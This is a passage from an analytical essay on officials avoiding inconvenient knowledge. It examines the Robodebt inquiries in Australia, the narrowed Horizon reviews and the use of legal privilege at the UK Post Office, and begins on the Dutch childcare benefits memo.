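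In August 2018, the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services draft advice that the legislation did not permit averaging as the scheme used it. Nobody had the draft finalised, and the department in effect acted as if it had never received the advice. Human Services kept raising debts based on averaging until November 2019.

This case easily meets two parts of the working test. Anyone who read the draft had strong grounds for suspicion, and a final opinion would have had consequences, including the obligation to consult on and disclose legal advice. The department also had a way to settle the matter, because it had already paid for the work and only needed to ask the firm to finish it.

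Choice is hard to establish here because the evidence is that nobody acted, and according to Anne Pulford, drafts were routine at Social Services. But if the people who asked for advice decide whether it becomes final, they can also drop whatever they dislike.

Someone who read the draft and let the scheme continue disregarded the advice rather than avoiding it. The department's secretary said she did not learn of the draft until November 2019. If that is right, she did not choose to be ignorant of it. Only someone who left the advice unfinished so that the department would not formally have it would meet the test. Kilgour did not have to decide whether anyone had done this, because none of the six referrals was about the Clayton Utz draft.

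### Defeats that nobody appealed

People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. It heard benefit cases first at a lower tier, which sat in private, did not publish its decisions and could not bind other cases. When the department lost there, the winner had no reason to appeal, so the ruling stayed private unless the department appealed. If it had, the upper tier would normally have published its decision, and a further appeal on a point of law could have produced a binding judgment from the Federal Court.

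On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled against the use of averaging. The lawyers at Human Services kept summaries of such cases, and by 18 May they had recorded that there were no grounds to appeal. This was odd because the department maintained that the scheme was lawful, and a lawyer who believed that would normally think Carney had made an error of law. The lawyers may have had another reason for their conclusion, such as evidence in that case that would have defeated the debt anyway.

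In July Peter Hanks, a senior barrister, criticized the scheme's legal basis at a conference. Stipnieks emailed Musolino from the audience as Hanks spoke. Musolino wrote to Campbell that evening that none of the criticisms were new. Holmes thought Musolino should have advised her superiors that the criticisms raised serious questions, and that the only rational explanation for her not doing so was that she expected them not to want that advice.

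A decision not to appeal may reflect strategic ignorance or ordinary thrift. Suppose a debt is worth $2,000 and an appeal costs $20,000 (both figures are invented). An official considering only that file would let it go, and 29 officials could each sensibly do the same without trying to avoid a court ruling. But hundreds of thousands of debts depended on the same legal question, and an agency that wanted the answer could have paid for one test case. Not appealing meets the working test only if someone saw this wider question and chose not to put it to a court. Musolino and others at Human Services knew that the tribunal was ruling against averaging, but the available evidence does not show that anyone considered a test case and rejected it.

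The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the tribunal's replacement publish first-instance benefit decisions that reach significant conclusions of law. The Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) lists this as implemented, through legislation that requires publication. A department that loses on an important point of law can therefore no longer keep the result private by not appealing.

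### What the Ombudsman did not ask for

In February 2017 the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for any legal advice it had on averaging. Officials sent the 2014 advice, which cast doubt on the method, and new advice that supported it. They said the two differed because Human Services had changed the scheme in response to their concerns and because they now understood it better. Human Services had made no substantive change. Holmes also found that the new advice was wrong and that pressure on the lawyer who wrote it had influenced its conclusion.

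In a draft appendix, the investigation team under Louise Macleod described how the averaging worked, set out its faults and concluded that the legislation did not authorise it. The Ombudsman's office removed the appendix before publication, and Kilgour found no explanation for this. The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, accepted Social Services' view that the scheme was lawful, against the team's recommendation.

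The office therefore had two conflicting pieces of advice from the department it was investigating and an adverse analysis by its own staff, but did not obtain its own legal opinion. This meets the first two parts of the working test. The fourth part is doubtful, because the Ombudsman did not run the scheme and would not have had to refund anything, although an adverse finding would have meant a dispute with two large departments. Without evidence of why Glenn took the departments' side, this is better described as a failure of scrutiny than as strategic ignorance.

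The Ombudsman's report still did a great deal of damage. Human Services had paused the scheme in January to make improvements, and the scheme resumed after the report came out. The report also gave officials a respectable reason to think the legal question was closed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme made five recommendations about the Ombudsman, including a legal duty on departments to help with its investigations and a stronger power for it to obtain information. Officials told Kilgour in February 2026 that all five were in place. None requires the Ombudsman to seek its own legal advice when a department's advice is in dispute.

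### Why the two inquiries disagreed

The anti-corruption body at first declined to investigate Holmes's referrals. It reversed that decision after its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest. Kilgour then held 35 days of private hearings between August and October 2025, at which the six people Holmes had referred and 33 other witnesses gave evidence. The departments also produced more documents, mostly copies of what Holmes had already seen.

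| | What Holmes found | What Kilgour found |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, manager at Human Services | Misled Cabinet about averaging | Corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services |
| Serena Wilson, senior official at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt conduct, for misleading the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, senior official at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
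| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services | Dishonestly held back legal advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary of Human Services | Helped to mislead Cabinet, and stopped both the request for legal advice and the PwC report | No corrupt conduct |
| Scott Morrison, minister for social services in 2015 | Let Cabinet be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry | No corrupt conduct |

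Both of Kilgour's adverse findings concerned people who had misled others. In February 2015, Withnell told colleagues at Social Services that the scheme would not involve averaging, when he knew it depended on averaging. Wilson misled the Ombudsman two years later. Kilgour did not uphold any finding that someone had dishonestly refrained from asking a question or giving advice.

One reason Kilgour and Holmes disagreed is the standard of proof. Kilgour decided facts on the balance of probabilities, but Australian law requires stronger evidence for more serious allegations, a principle that lawyers trace to *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938). Royal commissions often apply a similar standard, so the rule alone does not explain the disagreement. Holmes was more willing to infer what people knew from what they had received, and wrote that Musolino "must also have appreciated" how weak the case for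 averaging was. Kilgour wanted evidence that Musolino actually had, and found that the note Carmody had probably handed Musolino contained the phrase "reasonable arguments".

That was the version from which Carmody had removed the recommendation to seek outside advice. She thought she had also given Gladman's franker draft to Musolino, but could not be sure. If she had not, Musolino may have been more confident than the department's own lawyers because their doubts had been edited out before the paper reached her, even if nobody intended that effect.

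The lack of direct evidence was decisive in Campbell's case, and Kilgour's argument is persuasive. Holmes had inferred that Campbell stopped the request for legal advice because the work ended when she returned from leave and learned of the Ombudsman's investigation. But Campbell returned on the morning of 10 January, and the emails show that around midday Gladman circulated draft instructions and Carmody reported speaking to Hardiman. The lawyers kept working for three more days. Carmody, Musolino and Gladman all said that nobody had told them to stop. On 20 January Campbell wrote in an email that they had to make sure the scheme was "in accordance with the law", which would be strange if she had just blocked the advice.

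Kilgour also gave weight to how busy people were and how much they relied on others. Musolino was working around the clock, was not a specialist in social security law and depended on the specialists below her. In early 2017 Social Services, the department responsible for the legislation, maintained that the scheme was lawful. Kilgour added that the Ombudsman later agreed, but this is weak support because the Ombudsman's conclusion came after the January emails and the Ombudsman's own team had reached the opposite view.

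In February 2015 Morrison signed a paper indicating that the proposal might need new legislation. The version he took to Cabinet in March indicated that it did not. Holmes thought he should have asked what had changed, and in her report she raised the question of whether he had dishonestly refrained from asking. Kilgour accepted his evidence that he had not seen any relevant inconsistency. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission. The Cabinet committee sat for four to six hours at a time over six to eight weeks and worked mainly from summaries. Ministers relied on the heads of departments to vouch for the details. There is too little evidence that Morrison suspected anything for his case to meet the working test. It looks more like overload, or misplaced trust in the process.

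Kilgour also argued that if Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him that they now better understood how the scheme complied with the law. This may well be true, but it concerns whether asking would have helped and does little to explain why he did not ask.

Her argument from motive is less convincing. She thought it very unlikely that an official with Campbell's record would deceive Cabinet, partly because the illegality would in all likelihood soon have come to light, and she reasoned similarly about Morrison. But the scheme lasted for more than four years. Withnell and Wilson were also experienced officials, and she found that both had misled people. She did distinguish Halbert from Wilson, because Halbert had played no part in the 2015 decisions and had nothing to cover up. The argument also works better against an accusation of lying than against one of not asking.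 Failing to ask a question usually leaves no trace, so an official needs much less motive to do that than to tell a lie that could be exposed.

The two inquiries also addressed different questions. Kilgour interpreted the statute to mean that corrupt conduct requires dishonesty, partiality or a breach of public trust, and she wrote that serious maladministration is often not corrupt. She agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of how the departments had responded to doubts about the scheme's lawfulness. Clearing four people of corruption therefore does not rule out that they or others in their departments avoided the truth.

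In her account of January 2017, Kilgour rejected the finding that Campbell had stopped the legal advice, because she thought Golightly had most likely done so. She also described Golightly as "obsessively concerned" about being criticized for mismanaging the scheme. On both the legal review and the PwC report, Holmes and Kilgour largely agree that somebody at Human Services did not want the document, but they disagree about who it was. Blaming Golightly is risky because she has died and cannot answer, and the surviving witnesses have an interest in blaming her. However, her own emails support Kilgour's view of her part in the legal review.

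Kilgour ended by quoting Justice Murphy's remark from the first class-action settlement that, given a choice between a "stuff-up" and a conspiracy, one should usually choose the stuff-up. Murphy wrote this in 2021, before the Royal Commission obtained the documents both inquiries relied on. His choice also leaves out conduct that requires no conspiracy but is not simply a mistake. This seems to have happened in January 2017, when one official turned down a check and several others did not insist on it.

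### The rule on draft advice

The three-month limit for finalising a draft, or recording why it was not finalised, comes from the Royal Commission's recommendations 19.5, for Social Services, and 19.6, for Services Australia (formerly Human Services). If the rule had existed in 2018, officials would have had to finalise the Clayton Utz draft or record why not by about November of that year, twelve months before the scheme stopped raising averaged debts.

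In November 2024 the Australian Government listed recommendation 19.5 as implemented and recommendation 19.6 as ongoing. The Department of Social Services had issued guidance in November 2022, while the Royal Commission was still sitting, and the department's chief counsel had told staff to finalise outside legal advice as soon as practicable and not to leave it in draft indefinitely. In May 2023 the Attorney-General's Department told the heads of legal services across the federal public service that they could not disregard advice just because it was in draft, and that it was never acceptable to leave advice unfinished because it was unwelcome. At Services Australia, lawyers who find it impracticable to finalise a draft must now explain why in a file note.

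The update reprints both recommendations, including the three-month limit, but the government's responses do not mention a time limit at either department. They also do not describe any requirement at Social Services to record why a draft was left unfinished, although the update lists that recommendation as implemented. "As soon as practicable" is a much weaker instruction than a deadline, because an official who would prefer not to have the final advice can always say that finishing it is not yet practicable. Officials told Kilgour that by February 2026 the government had implemented most of the 13 recommendations on legal services and that a small number were still in progress, but she did not record which ones.

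The new standards at Services Australia, as the Australian Government describes them, cover advice from outside lawyers. It is unclear whether they would have applied in January 2017, when the drafts were internal and the department never sent its instructions to the Government Solicitor. A rule about finishing advice also does not require anyone to request it. For new schemes, budget proposals must now state whether they need legislation and whether the Government Solicitor has agreed with any legal advice on that point, but Robodebt had already been running for eighteen months when Golightly decided against a review.

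## Post Office Horizon: narrowed reviews and legal privilege

The Post Office repeatedly obtained reviews of Horizon, whereas officials in the Robodebt case turned down a legal review. This section therefore covers what the reviewers could examine, who read their findings and what happened next.

| Date | Review | Who asked for it | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Ismay report | The managing director | Reasons to trust Horizon |
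| 2012–15 | Second Sight | The Post Office, after pressure from MPs | "Systemic" faults, later individual complaints |
| 2013 | Clarke advice | The firm prosecuting for the Post Office | An expert witness and the duty to keep records |
| 2014 | Deloitte desk review | The Post Office | Documents about Horizon's controls |
| 2015–16 | Swift review | The chairman, at a minister's request | The response to complaints so far, and what else to do |
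| 2016 | Deloitte transaction review | The Post Office, after the Swift review | Transaction records and remote changes to them |

The public inquiry has not yet ruled on any of these. Its chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, released Volume 1 of his final report in July 2025. It covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, and leaves the question of fault for later, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. But Williams did find that some Post Office employees knew, or at the very least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors. In *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, Williams (2026) wrote in July that he would publish Volumes 2 to 6 together and was still "some months away" from finishing. For now, the evidence on the reviews consists of documents from the time, testimony and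 the work of outside researchers.

### The investigation nobody wanted to disclose

By early 2010, enough subpostmasters were blaming Horizon for their shortfalls that some managers discussed an independent investigation. Rob Wilson objected in an email that March. He headed the criminal law team at Royal Mail, which then owned the Post Office. He wrote that prosecutors would have to tell defendants about any investigation, and that defence lawyers would say the Post Office had lost confidence in its own system. He warned that judges might then halt the trials. He accepted that an investigation would be essential if anyone thought Horizon had a problem, but he understood its data to be sound.

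Wilson was right that a duty existed. Post Office Limited's *Closing Submissions* to the inquiry explain that a prosecutor in England must disclose material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining its case or helping the defence. This rule protects defendants once such material exists, but it also gives prosecutors a reason to avoid creating it.

Wilson feared the investigation itself, which would disrupt prosecutions even if it eventually cleared Horizon, whereas the operator in the worked example feared what a test might find. In the version of the example where repair costs 20, testing costs 7 on average and not testing costs 9, so the operator tests. If starting the test costs another 5 because prosecutions have to stop in the meantime, the average cost of testing rises to 12 and the operator refuses.

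Wilson's argument also left no practical way to check Horizon, because managers who doubted it would have to stop prosecuting before they could investigate, and the others had no reason to investigate. By his own account, Wilson did not doubt the system, so he does not meet the first part of the working test, which is having grounds for suspicion. The managers who suggested an investigation had better grounds, but there is little evidence that they were the ones who dropped the idea.

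That August, Rod Ismay, who ran the department that handled branch accounts, wrote a report on Horizon for the managing director, David Smith. Ismay told the inquiry that Smith had wanted a list of reasons for confidence in the system, and the report provided one. Ismay wrote that Horizon had no "backdoors" and that every entry therefore came from the branch. He also repeated and extended Wilson's point, writing that if the Post Office seemed to doubt its own system, prosecutions would have to stop and the Court of Appeal might ask about people already in prison.

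A company can reasonably collect the arguments on its own side, but it becomes a problem when executives later treat the collection as an investigation. Ismay's report also went out of date quickly. A few weeks later, Post Office and Fujitsu staff met to discuss a bug that had stopped some branches' accounts from balancing. One option was for Fujitsu to write a figure directly into a branch's account. The notes of the meeting record worries that this would raise questions about tampering, and that other branches would blame Horizon for their own shortfalls if they heard about the bug.

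### Second Sight and the word "systemic"

In 2012 a group of MPs led by James Arbuthnot persuaded the Post Office to bring in outside investigators, and it hired Second Sight, a small forensic accounting firm run by Ron Warmington and Ian Henderson. According to Hudgell Solicitors' *Inquiry Closing Submissions (Hudgell CP Group)* (2024), Second Sight was to look only for systemic problems, which the Post Office was sure did not exist. Hudgell represents subpostmasters, so this is one side's argument, but the submissions cite a recording from May 2013. In it Susan Crichton, the Post Office's general counsel, tells the accountants that Paula Vennells, the chief executive, did not think the review's scope included possible miscarriages of justice.

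A search for systemic faults can miss the faults that matter most in a criminal trial. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 branches each close their accounts once a month, and Horizon wrongly shows a shortfall in one account in 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest subpostmasters cause another 48, and the Post Office pursues every shortfall, a fifth of the people it pursues have taken nothing. An investigator would still conclude that the system generally works, but that conclusion gives little help to a jury deciding whether a particular shortfall was real.

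Second Sight's interim report of July 2013 made this confusion easy. The accountants had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems, a finding the Post Office readily quoted, but they had also found faults that affected 76 branches. Jonathan Swift, a barrister who studied the report for his own later review, says in *First Witness Statement of Jonathan Swift* (2024) that one fault affected 62 of those branches and another affected 14. The fault that affected 62 branches was the bug from the 2010 meeting.

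The Post Office then set up a mediation scheme for people with complaints, and Second Sight began to investigate their cases one by one. This much wider job led to a dispute over documents. Henderson told a parliamentary committee in February 2015 that the Post Office had not given him the complete prosecution files he needed. The Post Office said it had provided what it had agreed to. In March it closed the group overseeing the scheme and gave Second Sight notice, shortly before the firm finished its final report.

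The chairman of that group, the retired appeal judge Sir Anthony Hooper, had seen many of the cases. *The Perils of Independent Review* (Moorhead, Nokes and Helm, 2022) reports that at some point he apparently told a senior person at the Post Office that the subpostmasters were unlikely to have been dishonest and that Horizon was the more likely cause. If so, the Post Office ended the scheme after its own independent chairman had expressed doubts about its position. That looks more like disregarding information than avoiding it, although ending Second Sight's work also left some of the remaining questions unanswered.

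### The Clarke advice

The interim report immediately created a legal problem. Second Sight had learned of the two faults from Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence the Post Office had used in prosecutions. According to Swift's summary, Jenkins had vouched for the general integrity of the system in those cases.

Simon Clarke was a barrister at Cartwright King, the solicitors' firm that handled many of the prosecutions. In July 2013 he advised that Jenkins had known of bugs and failed to mention them, that this breached an expert's duty to the court, and that the Post Office should not use him as a witness again. Clarke's advice also meant that people already convicted might be entitled to know about the problem.

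The Post Office had meanwhile started a weekly conference call to gather information about Horizon's faults in one place. On 2 August Clarke wrote a second advice, because he had heard that someone had ordered the minutes of an earlier call to be "shredded". He had also heard the argument that the Post Office should keep no minutes because it would not have to disclose what it had never written down. Clarke replied that a prosecutor must record and keep relevant material, and that people who deliberately avoided doing so might be committing a crime.

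Clarke's advice is good evidence that someone at the Post Office understood the difference between knowing something and having a record of it, but he was reporting what others had told him, so it does not prove that anyone shredded anything. The participants in the call would still have known about the faults, and the aim was to keep that knowledge from defendants. This is closer to concealment than to avoiding knowledge, and destroying existing minutes would be outright concealment.

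The Post Office did respond to the first advice. Cartwright King went through old cases to see what it should disclose, and Brian Altman, a senior criminal barrister, reviewed the exercise. Swift understood from Altman's reports that the firm had sent out copies of Second Sight's interim report. But convicted subpostmasters did not receive Clarke's advice until 2020, during their appeals. Cartwright King had also run many of the prosecutions it was checking, and Moorhead and colleagues question whether the lawyers who did this checking were independent enough.

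### Deloitte's desk review

In 2014 the Post Office asked the accounting firm Deloitte to assess how much assurance it had that Horizon worked. Deloitte read the existing documents about the system's design and controls but did not test the software or check whether the controls operated as described. It concentrated on the version in use since 2010, although many of the disputed convictions predated that version.

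Deloitte found that a few Fujitsu staff had access that could in principle let them change or delete transaction records. It also described a tool Fujitsu could use to insert a transaction into a branch's accounts. The Post Office's lawyers received the report, and the board received a shorter briefing. The Post Office still kept denying that anyone could alter a branch's records remotely, and Moorhead and colleagues say this led it to mislead Parliament and others.

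A desk review is a sensible first step because it costs little and shows what to investigate further. Deloitte's showed that the obvious next question was how often Fujitsu had used its access, but nobody set out to answer it until after the Swift review.

### The Swift review

In September 2015 Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the minister responsible for the Post Office, asked its incoming chairman, Tim Parker, to look into the complaints. To help him, the Post Office hired Swift, who had until recently been the government's senior barrister in civil cases. Swift and a junior barrister, Christopher Knight, had to establish what the Post Office had done about the complaints since 2010 and whether it could reasonably do more. Swift drafted the first list of possible topics himself, and he says the Post Office's instructions were adequate and that it withheld nothing he asked for.

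Those terms were fairly broad, but the deadline was Christmas. Neither barrister was an expert in criminal law, and they did not try to repeat others' work. They relied on Altman's reports for the prosecutions. Altman had reviewed work by Cartwright King, which had been examining its own cases. Each review looked like a further check, but none of the later reviewers had examined the original files as extensively as Cartwright King had.

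Moorhead and colleagues also criticize the choice of interviewees. The barristers interviewed Arbuthnot and people from Fujitsu, Deloitte, Second Sight and the Post Office, but no subpostmasters. They invited Alan Bates, who led the campaign, but he declined because he no longer trusted the Post Office. They did not interview Hooper, on the ground that his concerns were "second order process matters", even though he had chaired the main system for handling complaints. Moorhead and colleagues do not know whether the barristers or the Post Office decided to leave him out. They also found no mention in the report of Clarke's advices or of Fujitsu's logs of known errors.

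The review was still the most thorough one the Post Office had received. Swift and Knight saw from Deloitte's work that Fujitsu could alter records, and noticed that this contradicted what the Post Office had been telling people. They made eight recommendations, including that an expert look for signs of bugs in the transaction logs of the branches that had complained. They also recommended finding out how Fujitsu had used its access over Horizon's lifetime, and taking advice on whether convicted people should be told of Deloitte's findings.

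Another recommendation concerned the Post Office's suspense account, which held money it could not match to any transaction. If a subpostmaster had paid to cover a shortfall that did not exist, a surplus should have appeared elsewhere, probably in the suspense account. The barristers also wanted advice on whether prosecutors had charged people with theft on little evidence to get them to plead guilty to false accounting.

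Swift described two faults that had come to light too late for Second Sight to consider. One of them had affected seven branches in the summer of 2015. He has since apologized for failing to recommend asking Altman whether the Post Office should disclose the faults in criminal cases.

Parker had a draft of the report in January 2016 and the final version on 8 February. He briefed the minister but did not give the report to his own board. Swift writes that it "never crossed my mind" that the board would not see it. Parker has denied hiding the report and says he was following legal advice. Moorhead and colleagues report the allegation that the advice came from Jane MacLeod, then the Post Office's general counsel. They think such advice would probably have been wrong or affected by a conflict of interest. MacLeod was not questioned about it at the inquiry because she declined to give oral evidence.

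An email from MacLeod after a call on 22 January records Swift as saying that Parker could discuss the whole report with the minister, but that giving her a copy might forfeit legal privilege and make it harder to refuse a freedom of information request. Swift says he does not remember anyone asking him about sharing it with the board. His warning about giving the report to the government does not obviously apply to the company's own directors, who are part of the client. Someone may have applied the advice too broadly, or Parker may have misunderstood it.

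Few people outside the Post Office learned what the review contained. In March 2020 a minister told a parliamentary committee that the chairman's review had found no systematic problem with Horizon. This summary omitted nearly all of the review's important content. The report became public in 2022, after a campaigner, Eleanor Shaikh, made a freedom of information request.

### Advice privilege and litigation privilege

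English law has two kinds of legal privilege, and the difference between them explains what the Post Office's lawyers did next.

Legal advice privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to give or get legal advice, even if no lawsuit is expected. The Swift review had a reasonable claim to this privilege because two barristers had written it for a client, although Moorhead and colleagues describe it as closer to a management review "through legal spectacles".

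Advice privilege generally does not cover what an accountant or engineer writes for the client. In *Three Rivers (No 5)* (2003), the Court of Appeal also held that it did not extend to information from employees outside the small group responsible for dealing with the lawyers. Advice privilege would therefore have given little protection to a Deloitte study of transaction logs, even if the general counsel had ordered it.

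Litigation privilege covers communications with outside experts if a lawsuit is under way or reasonably in contemplation and their dominant purpose is to conduct that lawsuit. The leading case is *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1980), which a widow brought after her husband died in a train collision. The board had written an internal report on the accident, partly to prevent another one and partly for its lawyers. Although the report's heading said it was for the board's solicitor, the House of Lords ordered the board to hand it over because preparing for litigation had been no more important a purpose than safety.

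On that reasoning, the work Swift recommended was not privileged if the Post Office did it to deal properly with the complaints, as he intended. It could become privileged only if its main purpose changed to defending a claim. That change became possible in April 2016, when subpostmasters led by Bates began a group action against the Post Office.

Neither kind of privilege makes a fact secret. If Deloitte had found that Fujitsu altered an account, the Post Office could have withheld Deloitte's report from the claimants, but it could not truthfully have told the court that no alteration took place. It would also have had to disclose the relevant logs, which existed before the lawsuit. But a claimant with thousands of technical logs and no expert analysis of them may never find the entry that matters. A client can give up privilege at any time, so the Post Office was always free to publish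 what it found.

### June 2016

On 24 May 2016 Rodric Williams, a solicitor employed by the Post Office, asked Swift whether, now that the subpostmasters had sued, the company could deal with the remaining steps through the lawsuit instead of through his recommendations. Swift does not remember the call that followed. Judging by later emails, he said that the barristers in the lawsuit were better placed to answer.

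Anthony de Garr Robinson led those barristers, and Andy Parsons, a solicitor at Bond Dickinson, instructed them. The Post Office Project's *Putting privilege at the centre of things* (2024), a commentary from the same research project as Moorhead's paper, quotes extensively from the emails between the two men. Parker had promised the minister that he would carry out the recommendations unless someone gave him a persuasive reason not to. Parsons told Robinson that the Post Office was looking to them for reasons, and in particular to Robinson's "magic QC seal".

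Parsons himself gave several reasons. The recommendations overlapped with issues in the lawsuit, so the Post Office would be paying for the same work twice, on two timetables, and the lawsuit would do it more thoroughly. Work done for Parker was also less likely to be privileged, and reporting it to the minister would create further risks to privilege and under freedom of information law. Parsons admitted it felt "somewhat unpleasant" to be giving Parker political cover, but he still thought ending the chairman's review was right.

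The argument about duplication has some merit, because a company being sued over its software has good reason to coordinate its experts, and two partly coordinated studies can contradict each other for trivial reasons. But the arguments about privilege concern who would see the results, and a company worried only about duplication could have commissioned one study and shared its results with the minister.

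Robinson replied that the point about privilege was "overriding", and he also thought the work would be very helpful in the lawsuit. But he asked whether the chairman would still have to have the work done if the lawyers took it over and later advised against it. Parsons answered that they would have to accept the risk that it never happened. The two lawyers had therefore recognized in writing that transferring the work could become a way to avoid learning what it would show.

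They discussed the matter at a conference on 9 June. According to a letter recording the outcome, Robinson advised stopping the chairman's follow-up and taking forward only four of the eight recommendations. Those four were to continue only as far as necessary to advance the Post Office's case, and in a form adapted to the lawsuit. The Post Office's legal team was to have sole control of the work, to strengthen the claim to privilege and keep the material from the claimants.

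Deloitte had by then begun examining 17 years of transactions to find out how often, and why, people had changed branch accounts remotely. The Post Office stopped that review in June, and Deloitte would do any further work on the subject for the lawyers defending the lawsuit. On 26 July Rodric Williams told Swift that Parker had acted on "strong" advice from counsel, and that "equivalent work" would go ahead in the lawsuit. He asked whether this raised any issue for Swift, who again deferred to the barristers in the lawsuit.

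Robinson told the inquiry that he could not reconcile the letter with his own emails from the day before. If the aim was to protect the work, advising the Post Office not to do half of it made no sense. He suggested that the letter might not record all of his advice, or that the other four recommendations might already have been dealt with. Either is possible, and The Post Office Project does not accuse him of wrongdoing.

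Economic theory supports his point about the missing four. Privilege lets a litigant use the results that help it and withhold those that do not. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a firm with that freedom tests more than a firm that has to reveal everything. Privilege alone therefore gave the Post Office a reason to do all the work and withhold the unfavorable results. If people dropped any unfinished work, they must have had another reason, which could have been cost, a belief that the work was irrelevant to the lawsuit, or a preference for not knowing.

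The transfer also changed the work that continued. That work could be privileged only if its dominant purpose was the lawsuit, so the phrase about advancing the Post Office's case was partly legally required. But a study designed to help defend a claim may cover only the claimants' branches and end once their experts' points have been answered. Swift had wanted to know what had happened to everyone who complained, including people who had been convicted and were not suing.

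Robinson's main defence is that he was advising only on the civil claim. Jason Beer, counsel to the inquiry, asked whether recommendations that might uncover miscarriages of justice should still have been carried out quickly and openly. Robinson said that was a matter for criminal lawyers. He accepted that if the client had other interests to consider, it needed other advice, and he did not know whether anyone had given it.

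This fairly describes how barristers work, since they answer the questions solicitors put to them. As a result, Swift left the decision to the litigation team, Robinson left the criminal side to criminal lawyers, and Parker could say he had taken strong advice. Sharing responsibility made people more selfish in laboratory experiments, though the lawyers here may not have been selfish at all. Still, nobody who had all the relevant information was responsible for asking whether the Post Office should find out if it had convicted innocent people.

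### The iniquity exception

Under the iniquity exception in English law, privilege does not protect communications that further a crime, a fraud or comparable wrongdoing. The exception goes back to *R v Cox and Railton* (1884), in which two men had asked a solicitor how to keep property from a creditor. The court held that the conversation was not privileged, even though the solicitor did not know their plan. A client who confesses to a past fraud and asks for help with the defence keeps the privilege. In *Al Sadeq v Dechert* (2024), the Court of Appeal held that a party relying on the exception must usually show that the wrongdoing more likely than not occurred.

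Sam Stein, a barrister for subpostmasters, asked Robinson about this at the inquiry. Robinson accepted that he had not considered whether the exception might apply, or whether the material qualified for privilege at all. The Post Office Project calls this unsurprising but important, because the Swift review was about possible miscarriages of justice, with some suggestion of impropriety.

It is far from clear that the exception would have applied. Litigation privilege allows a party to keep unhelpful research from an opponent, and a court would not treat wanting to do so as iniquity. Anyone relying on the exception would have had to show that the Post Office was using its lawyers to further a separate wrong, such as misleading the court or hiding from convicted people something that a prosecutor had to disclose. The second possibility deserved some thought in June 2016, because prosecutors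 in England are expected to disclose new material that casts doubt on a conviction, and one of the recommendations before the lawyers concerned such disclosure.

The Post Office Project also argues that if the people who diverted the review did so for improper reasons, knowingly or recklessly, correct advice about privilege would not make the diversion proper, because the adviser had answered only the question the client chose to ask. In the deep fryer case, the lawyer likewise gave an honest opinion without knowing that his client had copied the product.

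### What people knew about remote access

Whether Fujitsu could change branch accounts remotely is a separate question from how often it had done so. The answer to the first question was available inside the Post Office for years. Its staff discussed an alteration by Fujitsu in 2010, Deloitte described the access in 2014, and Parker read about it in January 2016. After that, a denial by someone who had read these documents was concealment, or at best carelessness about the truth. Robinson had told the Post Office at their first meeting that it would have to be honest on the subject. Yet Moorhead and colleagues write that the Post Office defended the group action until 2019 partly by arguing that secret remote access was impossible. They think Parker and MacLeod knew or ought to have known otherwise, and that their part in the litigation needs investigation.

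The answer to the second question was not available because nobody had finished looking for it. In June 2016 the Post Office stopped the review that was meant to find it. The working test for strategic ignorance is at least partly met here, because Parker had specific grounds for suspicion in Swift's report, an inquiry had begun, and a bad result could have helped the claimants and reopened convictions. There is also written evidence that the lawyers were thinking about who would see the results, which is missing for the Clayton Utz draft in Australia.

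It is unclear whether Parker or Parsons chose to remain ignorant. Parker heard that equivalent work would continue in the lawsuit. If he believed this, he agreed to move the inquiry rather than end it, and he may have thought he was getting a better one. Parsons knew that some of the work might never happen, but his emails are about managing a lawsuit and do not show whether he suspected that Horizon had caused the shortfalls. The case for strategic ignorance would be much stronger against anyone who knew that the work was about to lapse and wanted that result.

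The courts have not settled what individuals knew. In *R v Hamilton* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and held that the Post Office had known of serious issues with Horizon's reliability. Post Office Limited points out that the court was describing the organization's combined knowledge, because the law treats the company as the prosecutor. It argues that the inquiry should not attribute this knowledge to every employee, and should criticize people only for what they knew or should have asked about. This argument is sound, and the working test looks at individuals for the same reason, but it also serves the company's interests because its former executives are facing criticism.

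Post Office Limited also asks the inquiry to bear in mind ordinary failings of judgement, including the tendency to look for evidence that confirms one's beliefs and the "ostrich effect", in which people avoid information they expect to be unpleasant. The company says that these biases do not excuse anyone. But if McGoey is right that people who avoid knowledge already have some of it, the ostrich effect is an odd thing to offer in mitigation. Hudgell Solicitors say instead that some people at the Post Office knew, were reckless or were wilfully blind, and that there were questions "screaming to be asked".

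The police are also considering individuals. Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, reports for the radio station LBC that detectives have interviewed 12 of the 15 suspects under caution and are still waiting for the rest of the inquiry's report. Perverting the course of justice may be a relevant offence, but Hudgell Solicitors note that it requires a positive act, not just a failure to act. Shredding minutes to keep them from defendants could qualify, as could knowingly making a false statement to a court. Declining to commission a review, or letting one lapse, would not be enough by itself.

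## Dutch childcare benefits: a legal memo not acted on and records withheld

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the Dutch tax administration, wrote a memo telling its benefits managers that they had treated a group of parents unlawfully. The managers read and discussed the memo, but Parliament only found out about it more than three years later.

Most of the evidence about the memo's path comes from PwC Netherlands' *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo-Palmen'* (2021). The Finance Ministry commissioned the report after the prime minister promised parliament an independent investigation. PwC interviewed 38 people and obtained the digital records of 53. The report identifies officials only by job title and does not judge their conduct. One member of the 2017 management team refused an interview.

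### What Palmen advised

In 2014 Toeslagen, the part of the tax administration that pays benefits, stopped childcare benefit for about 300 parents. They all used one childminding agency that investigators suspected of fraud. Officials called the case CAF-11. Toeslagen left some of the parents' objections unanswered for two years. In November 2016 the National Ombudsman announced an investigation, and soon afterwards a manager asked Palmen to look at how Toeslagen was handling the case.

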